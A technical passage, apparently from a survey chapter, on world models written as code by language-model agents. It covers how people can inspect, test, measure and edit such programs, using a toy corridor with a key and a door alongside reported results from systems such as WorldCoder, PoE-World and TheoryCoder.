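No single line contains the program's prediction, which depends on all the experts that apply and on their weights. The same line of Python can have almost no effect on the prediction or make it nearly certain, depending on a weight chosen by the optimizer, not the LLM. To work out the prediction by hand, a reader would have to collect the relevant experts, look up their weights and multiply their weighted predictions, so it is more practical to run the program.

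The program that people can check quickly is badly wrong. The better one is too long to check by reading alone, and it still gets most whole observations wrong.

Newer agents also write long programs. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, Schema's program had 2,012 lines without comments. A variant of the agent that described the world in prose had 6,133 lines of notes by then. The program is shorter and people can run it, but checking 2,000 lines is still a lot of work.

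### Names and comments

People often read code by its names and comments, and these can be wrong without affecting what the program does. This version of the corridor's rule for moving looks correct:

```python
door_is_shut = not has_key   # the agent can't pass a shut door
if 0 <= target <= 5 and not (target == 4 and door_is_shut):
    cell = target
```

The comment describes the real rule, and the second line applies it correctly to a variable called `door_is_shut`. But that variable depends on the key, not the door, so an agent with the key walks through the shut door. This is the same error as in version B, but the comment and the variable name make it harder to notice.

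Published programs can also mislead readers unintentionally. The three experts that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print as examples are all called `alter_player_objects`, so their names don't distinguish a jump from a ride on a conveyor belt. In the helper classes they wrote for the LLM, assigning to an object's `center_x` actually changes its velocity. Courtis and colleagues inspected a program that had to organize its rules by type of object. It had an entry for each type, but several entries led to the same rule for objects that don't move, and others led to a general fallback, so the program distinguished fewer types than it listed.

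### Running the program to find out what it predicts

Names and comments have no effect when the program runs. To find the error in the corridor, a person can ask what happens if the agent has the key, stands in front of the shut door and goes right:

```python
transition((3, True, False), "right")   # returns (4, True, False)
```

Schema gives its LLM a similar tool, which returns the program's prediction for any action in the current situation. A person could use it just as well.

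Single questions help only if the person asks the right ones. A property test asks many questions at once by checking a general statement on a large number of inputs. For example, carrying the key should make no difference to how the agent walks:

```python
for cell in range(6):
    for door_open in (False, True):
        for move in ("left", "right"):
            with_key = transition((cell, True, door_open), move)
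            without_key = transition((cell, False, door_open), move)
            assert with_key[0] == without_key[0]
```

The correct program passes all 24 comparisons. The disguised program fails at cell 3, where the agent gets through the shut door only when it has the key. Whoever writes this test needs to know only that keys don't affect walking, not where the door is or what the next state should be.

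A coverage report lists the lines that ran while the program reproduced the records. Suppose the LLM has added a rule that toggling an open door shuts it, but the agent never does this in its first ten actions. The line for that rule is then missing from the report, which shows that the rule is still a guess. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that agents could use coverage to guide their exploration, because exploring an environment resembles testing the program that models it, but they haven't tried this.

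A report of 100% coverage would give a reader false confidence in the disguised program, because running a line doesn't show that it is right. The program reproduces all ten records, which together run every line. The condition for the door is true in one record and false in another.

People can also compare versions after each revision, usually by reading the changed lines, which is practical for small edits. In the three-level test of OPINE-World, the LLM changed about 800 lines over 14 rounds even with its notes, an average of nearly 60 lines per revision.

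A person who reads only the changed lines can also miss some of their effects. In the game about mirrored shapes, the edit for level 3 broke the program's predictions for level 1, which someone reading only that edit could easily have missed. *Schema* reports that further revisions in that run introduced another error. When a piece moves one cell to the left, its reflection should move one cell to the right, but the program now moved it two.

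Running the old and new versions of the program on the same inputs finds such changes. The inputs don't have to come from the records, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the correct prediction. They can include situations the agent has never been in. The person can then look at each input for which the prediction changed and decide whether the change makes sense.

### What people can do with a neural model

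Several of these tests also work on a neural world model. Researchers can give it a situation and an action, check its prediction, and see whether that prediction changes after further training. They can also sample long rollouts and watch them for errors, which may be obvious. Piriyakulkij and colleagues give the example of Diamond, a neural world model for games. After training on almost 100 hours of play, it still predicted that players could teleport or walk through walls.

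If a player walks through a wall in a rollout, a viewer can tell that the model is wrong, but not when else it will make this mistake. The corridor program's code contains the condition that lets the agent through the door, so a reader can work out every state in which it applies.

Another method for neural models is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a variable, such as whether a door is open, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the network contains this information, but not that it uses the information to predict whether the player can get through. With code, a person can run the program once with `door_open` set to true and once with it set to false, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes.

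The advantage of code is therefore greatest when the state has named variables and each rule is in one place. PoE-World loses part of this advantage by combining weighted experts. A person can still set the variables and run the model, but an unexpected prediction may come from dozens of experts and their weights.

### Measuring readability

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes LINT, an automatic interpretability score for programs that choose actions. One LLM describes a program in English, and another tries to reconstruct the program from that description alone. The score is the similarity between the original and the reconstruction. The researchers tested LINT on obfuscated programs, which do the same thing as the originals but are deliberately hard to follow. They assumed that obfuscation makes a program less interpretable,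 and the obfuscated programs did score lower, both for programming problems and for programs that choose actions.

The score takes little effort to compute, but it measures what LLMs can describe, and people may struggle with code that an LLM explains easily. It also doesn't measure whether a program is right. If the corridor program openly used `not has_key` as the condition for blocking the way, an LLM could describe and reconstruct it perfectly. With the misleading name, the first LLM might describe the real rule instead, and the reconstruction would differ from the original. But only one condition would differ, so the score would probably drop very little.

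Software engineers also measure complexity directly. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it is 1 for a function without branches and rises with each condition. The corridor's transition function scores 11. Courtis and colleagues calculated it for the programs they compared on 757 recorded actions. The table lists the scores beside each version's accuracy on new steps.

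| Version of OPINE-World | Lines | Functions | Complexity of the most complex function | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,004 | 61 | 38 | 84% |
| All rules in one transition function | 915 | 18 | 257 | 73% |
| Rules organized by type of object | 1,107 | 71 | 49 | 64% |
| No table of outcomes | 949 | 48 | 52 | 72% |
| No notes or comments | 709 | 71 | 41 | 67% |

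The version without notes wrote the shortest programs, split into many small functions, but they were among the least accurate. The version with one transition function had by far the highest complexity but came second in accuracy. The exact order means little with only five programs per version, but a program that looks tidy by these measures isn't necessarily more accurate. Versions A and B of the corridor's door rule show why, since `not door_open` and `not has_key` have the same complexity.

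Courtis and colleagues also have software read the programs for mistakes. One check rejects any program that refers to the file with the recorded history, so the LLM can't simply look up the answers. A separate LLM critic regularly reviews programs that already reproduce all the records, looking for constants that fit only one layout, missing interactions and generalizations without enough evidence. If a finding needs new observations, the agent keeps it as an open question and plans an experiment. The critic targets errors that replay misses, but the reported experiments don't isolate how much it helps. It is also the same model as the program writer, Claude Opus 4.8, so the two may share mistaken assumptions.

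There is much less evidence about human readers. According to the LINT paper, there was no known earlier systematic evaluation of how interpretable programmatic policies are. The paper suggests cost as the reason, since the test readers might have to be programmers. For synthesized world models, no published study seems to have asked people to predict what a program will do or to find errors planted in one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues call a program-based world model an "interpretable interface", and *Schema* describes such programs as interpretable, but neither paper tests this with readers.

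The closest thing to such a test is a review by Courtis and colleagues of why OPINE-World did worse without its table of outcomes. They compared paired runs of all 25 games by hand and identified a specific failure of exploration in 13 of them, such as an overlooked button. In three games, the review notes gave no reason for the result. This suggests experts can often reconstruct what went wrong. But these readers knew the system well and had the agent's notes and a full record of its actions as well as the program. They were also explaining failures that had already happened, which someone auditing a program before the agent uses it cannot do.

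A direct test would ask people what a program returns for particular states and actions, letting one group run the code and the other only read it. The questions would have to include cases the program gets wrong. Version B, for instance, is wrong on only one of the corridor's 56 reachable state-action pairs. Ten pairs chosen at random would include that one only 18% of the time, so most readers could get a perfect score by assuming that the door works normally.

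## Reusing and editing the program in related environments

After learning the corridor, an agent may get a new task there, meet an object it has never seen, or find that the door works differently. If only the goal changes, say from reaching the last cell to fetching the key, the LLM adds a case to the reward program, and the transition function and old records stay correct. If a patch of lava appears, the old records still hold, but the agent needs new ones to learn what lava does, and the LLM has to extend the transition function. If the door now needs two keys, the LLM has to revise a rule that used to be right, and some of the old records no longer hold.

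### WorldCoder's five environments

Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on a curriculum of five MiniGrid environments that introduced new goals and new objects but did not change the rules. WorldCoder kept its program from one environment to the next, and each episode used a new random level.

| Environment | Goal | What the program needed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room | "get to the green goal square" | everything |
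| Key and door | "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" | new transition rules |
| Unlock | "open the door" | a new reward |
| Fetch | "fetch a green ball" | a new reward and new transition rules |
| Unlock and pick up | "pick up the red box" | new transition rules |

Only "open the door" required no new interactions. In the other environments, the agent still had to experiment with the new objects, but it needed fewer episodes than a version of WorldCoder that learned each environment from scratch.

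The result for "open the door" is a mild test of transfer, because the agent had already opened doors on its way to the goal in the previous environment. The new plan was the first part of an earlier one. A new goal can also lead the agent into situations where nobody has checked the program. If the next instruction had been to leave the key in the far room, the agent would have needed a correct rule for dropping things, which neither earlier goal required.

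### The same objects in a new arrangement

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested whether rules learned in one level still work when the same kinds of object appear in a different layout. They altered Montezuma's Revenge to use a map modeled on another game, Kangaroo. PoE-World began the altered game with the experts it had learned from the original. It got no new demonstration but could refine the experts as it played, and it reached the key nearly as often as in the original. An expert that moves the player up when the player touches a ladder doesn't refer to any particular ladder, so it works on new ones too.

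The small size of the experts may not be what made this possible. WorldCoder's single program also predicted object attributes seven points better in the altered version than on random frames of the original, the same gain as PoE-World. It failed to reach the key because it had lacked some necessary rules from the start. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that modularity and code are separate properties, since a program can be one large block and a neural network can consist of modules.

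### General abstractions with a different program for each game

An abstract action such as "move to the flag" makes sense in almost any grid world, but the buttons that get the player there depend on the game. TheoryCoder, the agent introduced in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), keeps these two kinds of knowledge separate. People write the abstract actions in the planning language PDDL. GPT-4o then writes a Python transition function for each game, starting from up to ten random actions and a description of the game.

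In the corridor, a standard PDDL planner might produce the abstract plan "fetch the key, open the door, move to the goal." For each step, breadth-first search runs the Python program until a function that checks for the step's effect returns true. It would find "right, right, pickup", then "right, toggle", then "right, right". In a large environment, three short searches take much less time than one long search. On one level of Sokoban, splitting the search this way reduced planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4.

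The table below compares TheoryCoder with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 that wrote its plans directly and could try each level up to six times. BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with English instructions. In Push Boulders, the player dissolves poison with boxes.

| Game | Levels | Calls to o1 | Levels o1 failed | Calls by TheoryCoder | Levels without a new call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
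| Push Boulders | 4 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 49 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 39 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

On 31 of the 39 levels, TheoryCoder could use its existing program unchanged. Comparing the number of calls somewhat favors TheoryCoder, because o1 has to make at least one call per level to produce a plan, and TheoryCoder also had abstractions that people designed for each game. For Sokoban, these included a condition that no box may get stuck in a corner. But o1 failed four of the 13 Baba Is You levels even when it received the true transition function and a winning abstract plan.

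In Baba Is You, the player changes the rules by pushing words around to form sentences. For example, "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. A program that stores the current sentences in its state can handle such a change without any edit to its code. TheoryCoder's printed revision does this only partly, because it checks for the exact sentence "rock is flag" and wouldn't predict what "wall is flag" does.

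TheoryCoder learned a program for one version of Baba Is You and used it to complete all 40 levels of another version with no further learning, even when the winning object or its color changed. The two versions look different but share their basic rules, and the second has fewer rules.

### Learning the abstractions too

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the human design. In TheoryCoder-2, GPT-4o also writes the abstract actions, guided by a toy example of an "eat" action that requires something to be uneaten and makes it eaten. The agent keeps these actions and reuses them in later games. It learned "move to" in a labyrinth, "pick up" from a task with a key, and "unlock" from a task with a key and a door. Three larger BabyAI levels then required both "pick up" and "unlock".

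The table shows how many LLM tokens each agent used. The middle column is for a version of TheoryCoder-2 that started every level without any abstractions or program. MiniHack is a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. The total for WorldCoder is the sum of its 13 results, because the total printed in the paper is too low.

| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | From scratch | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
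| Maze | 19,737 | 21,236 | 56,085 |
| BabyAI, pick up | 8,588 | 8,588 | 18,013 |
| BabyAI, unlock | 33,116 | 33,116 | 97,938 |
| BabyAI, combined level 1 | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 |
| BabyAI, combined level 2 | 2,528 | 45,175 | 120,200 |
| BabyAI, combined level 3 | 2,454 | 45,017 | 120,375 |
| MiniHack, larger room | 0 | 4,837 | 0 |
| MiniHack, enemy and wand | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 |
| All 13 tasks | 121,529 | 268,241 | 678,294 |

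The three combined levels account for 87% of the tokens TheoryCoder-2 saved by not starting from scratch. Learning the two skills and then solving the first combined level took 43,665 tokens, hardly fewer than the 44,725 for solving that level from scratch. Learning the skills first therefore saves many tokens only if more levels of this kind follow. In the maze, where the agent could reuse "move to", the saving was just 7%.

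Reuse doesn't guarantee success. Every agent, including TheoryCoder-2, failed the second combined level. WorldCoder also needed no tokens in the larger MiniHack room, so reusing an ordinary transition function was enough there.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that the learned abstractions depended on how objects were named. When an open door and a closed door were two kinds of object, the LLM's code for recognizing them wrongly treated an open door as having disappeared from the state. The code was consistently correct when a door was one object with true-or-false properties, as in the corridor.

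### Shared subroutines

An abstraction can also be an ordinary function that several programs call. Library learning builds a collection of such functions automatically. It became well known through DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. DreamCoder solves a set of problems with small programs, then looks for pieces that its solutions share. It turns a piece into a new function if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions. For example, if three programs contain the same 60-bit piece, the three copies take 180 bits. If a function takes 70 bits to define and 12 bits for each call, the total falls to 106. The function also makes the next search easier, because a solution that uses it needs fewer parts.

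WorldCoder has no such library. The LLM continues to debug the old program, and Tang and colleagues suggest shared subroutines as a future improvement.

Coding agents can organize their code this way without a separate procedure. During *Schema*'s long run in MazeBench, functions were, on average, called from more and more places in the program. After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later, the agent reached a new room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to the program, kept the sliding rule and found a route of 38 actions. All 38 predictions were correct. By then the LLM's context had been shortened at least 20 times, so the agent would probably have lost the rule if it hadn't stored it outside the context.

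Sharing a function also means that an edit to the sliding rule can improve or worsen the predictions for every icy room. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. Its agent keeps Python classes for the objects in its environment and stores useful procedures in separate files, which must use those classes. Whenever the LLM proposes an update, the system runs every stored procedure and rejects the update if one of them crashes. This catches older code that still uses a renamed property's old name. It wouldn't catch code that checks for the key instead of checking whether the door is open, because that code runs without an error.

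With GPT-4.1-mini, this agent completed 34.8% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text environment with science experiments, compared with 24.2% for WorldCoder. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, it completed 41.7% and WorldCoder completed 25.4%, but an agent that stored its lessons as plain text completed 60.1%.

### A door that needs two keys

Suppose the corridor's door now needs two keys, and the second one is in cell 1. Someone who knows this could edit the transition function by hand:

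```python
START = (0, False, False, False)                                # changed

def transition(state, action):
    cell, has_key, door_open, has_second = state                # changed
    if action in ("left", "right"):
        target = cell + (1 if action == "right" else -1)
        if 0 <= target <= 5 and (target != 4 or door_open):
            cell = target
    elif action == "pickup" and cell == 2:
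        has_key = True
    elif action == "pickup" and cell == 1:                      # new
        has_second = True                                       # new
    elif action == "toggle" and cell == 3 and has_key and has_second:  # changed
        door_open = True
    return (cell, has_key, door_open, has_second)               # changed
```

The door's rule is a single condition, but the edit changes six lines because the state has to record the second key. Code elsewhere that was written for three variables will crash, including the function that returns a reward program for each goal and the checks on reachable states. The crashes are inconvenient, but each one shows where the program still needs an update. The original reward program still works because it reads only the agent's cell.

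The ten old records also need the fourth variable, set to `False`. The new program then reproduces all of them except the ninth, in which the agent opened the door with one key. That record was correct when the agent made it but no longer is. If it stays in the acceptance test, the test will reject the correct program and prompt the LLM to restore the old rule.

Once the agent has tried one key on the new door and failed, the old and new records contradict each other, and no deterministic program can reproduce both. WorldCoder could not resolve this contradiction, because it only adds records and assumes that the rules never change. Someone has to delete the old record or add a variable that identifies which version of the door each record came from.

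Running the edited program on all the old records is still worthwhile, because every mismatch is either an intended change or a mistake in the edit. Here, the only mismatch is intended.

The other tests also have to run again. The agent can now reach 22 states, up from 14. They include the goal, and the agent is not past a shut door in any of them. The shortest plan has eight actions: right, pickup, right, pickup, right, toggle, right, right. If the editor had changed the door's condition but forgotten the new pickup rule, the door would never open and the reachability check would fail.

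Another mistake would pass all these tests. Instead of adding a variable for each key, the editor might count them:

```python
elif action == "pickup" and cell in (1, 2):
    keys = min(keys + 1, 2)
```

This lets the agent pick up the same key twice. The goal is still reachable and the invariant still holds. The program also reproduces the same nine records, because the agent never tried a second pickup in them. But breadth-first search, trying the actions in the same order as before, now returns right, right, pickup, pickup, right, toggle, right, right. In the real corridor, the agent would arrive at the door with one key. A short property test would catch this mistake by checking that a second pickup in the same cell changes nothing.

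Such side effects can be large. In *Schema*'s game about mirrored shapes, the faulty edit made without the replay tool lowered the share of recorded steps that the program reproduced from 97.7% to 65.2%.

### Correcting one rule among many

In a single program, a corrected condition takes effect as soon as the program runs. In a weighted product of experts like PoE-World, other experts can outweigh the correction. Suppose an expert from the old corridor, with weight 2, gives a probability of 0.98 to the door opening when the agent toggles it with one key. A person adds an expert with weight 1 that gives a probability of 0.98 to the door staying shut. The old expert contributes odds of 49² to 1 for "open" and the new one contributes odds of 49 to 1 for "shut", so the product still gives "open" a probability of 0.98. The new expert would need a weight of 3 to give "shut" that probability instead.

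Deleting the old expert may not be enough, because PoE-World writes several experts for the same event when the cause is uncertain. Another expert might predict that toggling next to the door opens it, without checking for a key. The person would have to find every expert that still predicts the old result.

The correction may also disappear when PoE-World next fits its weights. Suppose the records contain 20 cases from the old corridor in which one key opened the door and three from the new corridor in which it didn't. The best fit gives "open" a probability of about 20/23, or 87%. Only the difference between the two experts' weights matters here, so the penalty on large weights pushes the new expert's weight to zero or below. PoE-World removes low-weight experts, so it then deletes the person's correction. As with the single program, the person also has to deal with the old records.

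A product of experts makes it easier to add the second key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues let every expert read the whole history, partly because adding a variable to a shared state would change the input of every other expert. An expert for the door can check the history to see whether the agent has picked up something in both cell 1 and cell 2, and the experts for walking don't need to change.

### Edits by people

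Papers often present editability as an advantage of code. Chen and colleagues call rules in this form "inspectable, testable, and revisable". Ahmed and colleagues argue that a learner can change one part of a program after a handful of observations, which is hard to do with a neural network. Their results support this for edits by an LLM, though some edits were wrong. On one level of Baba Is You, rocks and goop destroy each other. GPT-4o first removed only the rock, then made the goop disappear when the player touched it, then changed an unrelated rule about the flag. It got the rule right on the fourth call.

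In WorldCoder, TheoryCoder and *Schema*, the LLM edits the program when a prediction by the program fails. There seems to be no published experiment in which people corrected a synthesized world model and researchers then measured how the agent's behavior changed. The closest precedent that Ahmed and colleagues mention is a 2023 system by Guan and colleagues, in which an LLM writes a planning model in PDDL and people help refine it. Such a model is easier to correct than a simulator that has to predict every step, because it describes abstract actions and their effects.

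People can also give an agent partial knowledge before it starts learning. RLang, by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), is a language for stating such knowledge about an environment or about how to act in it. For example, someone could specify that the door needs two keys and leave the agent to learn how walking works. Tang and colleagues suggest combining RLang with WorldCoder, but they didn't test this.

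It may be easier for people to correct an English description and have the LLM update the code. In *Memento 3* (2026), the agent writes its current hypotheses in a rulebook, turns them into a program, and checks that program against both the rulebook and the recorded interactions. In the paper's example, the agent starts with a rule that a badge is mirrored. When the badge changes in a way that contradicts this rule, the LLM replaces it with a clockwise rotation and then updates the code. A person could correct the same rulebook without reading any Python.

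In the chess-like game, the LLM added the missing tiebreak rule as soon as the written description stated it, which gives some idea of how well this can work. But the researcher knew exactly which rule was missing because he had left it out himself.
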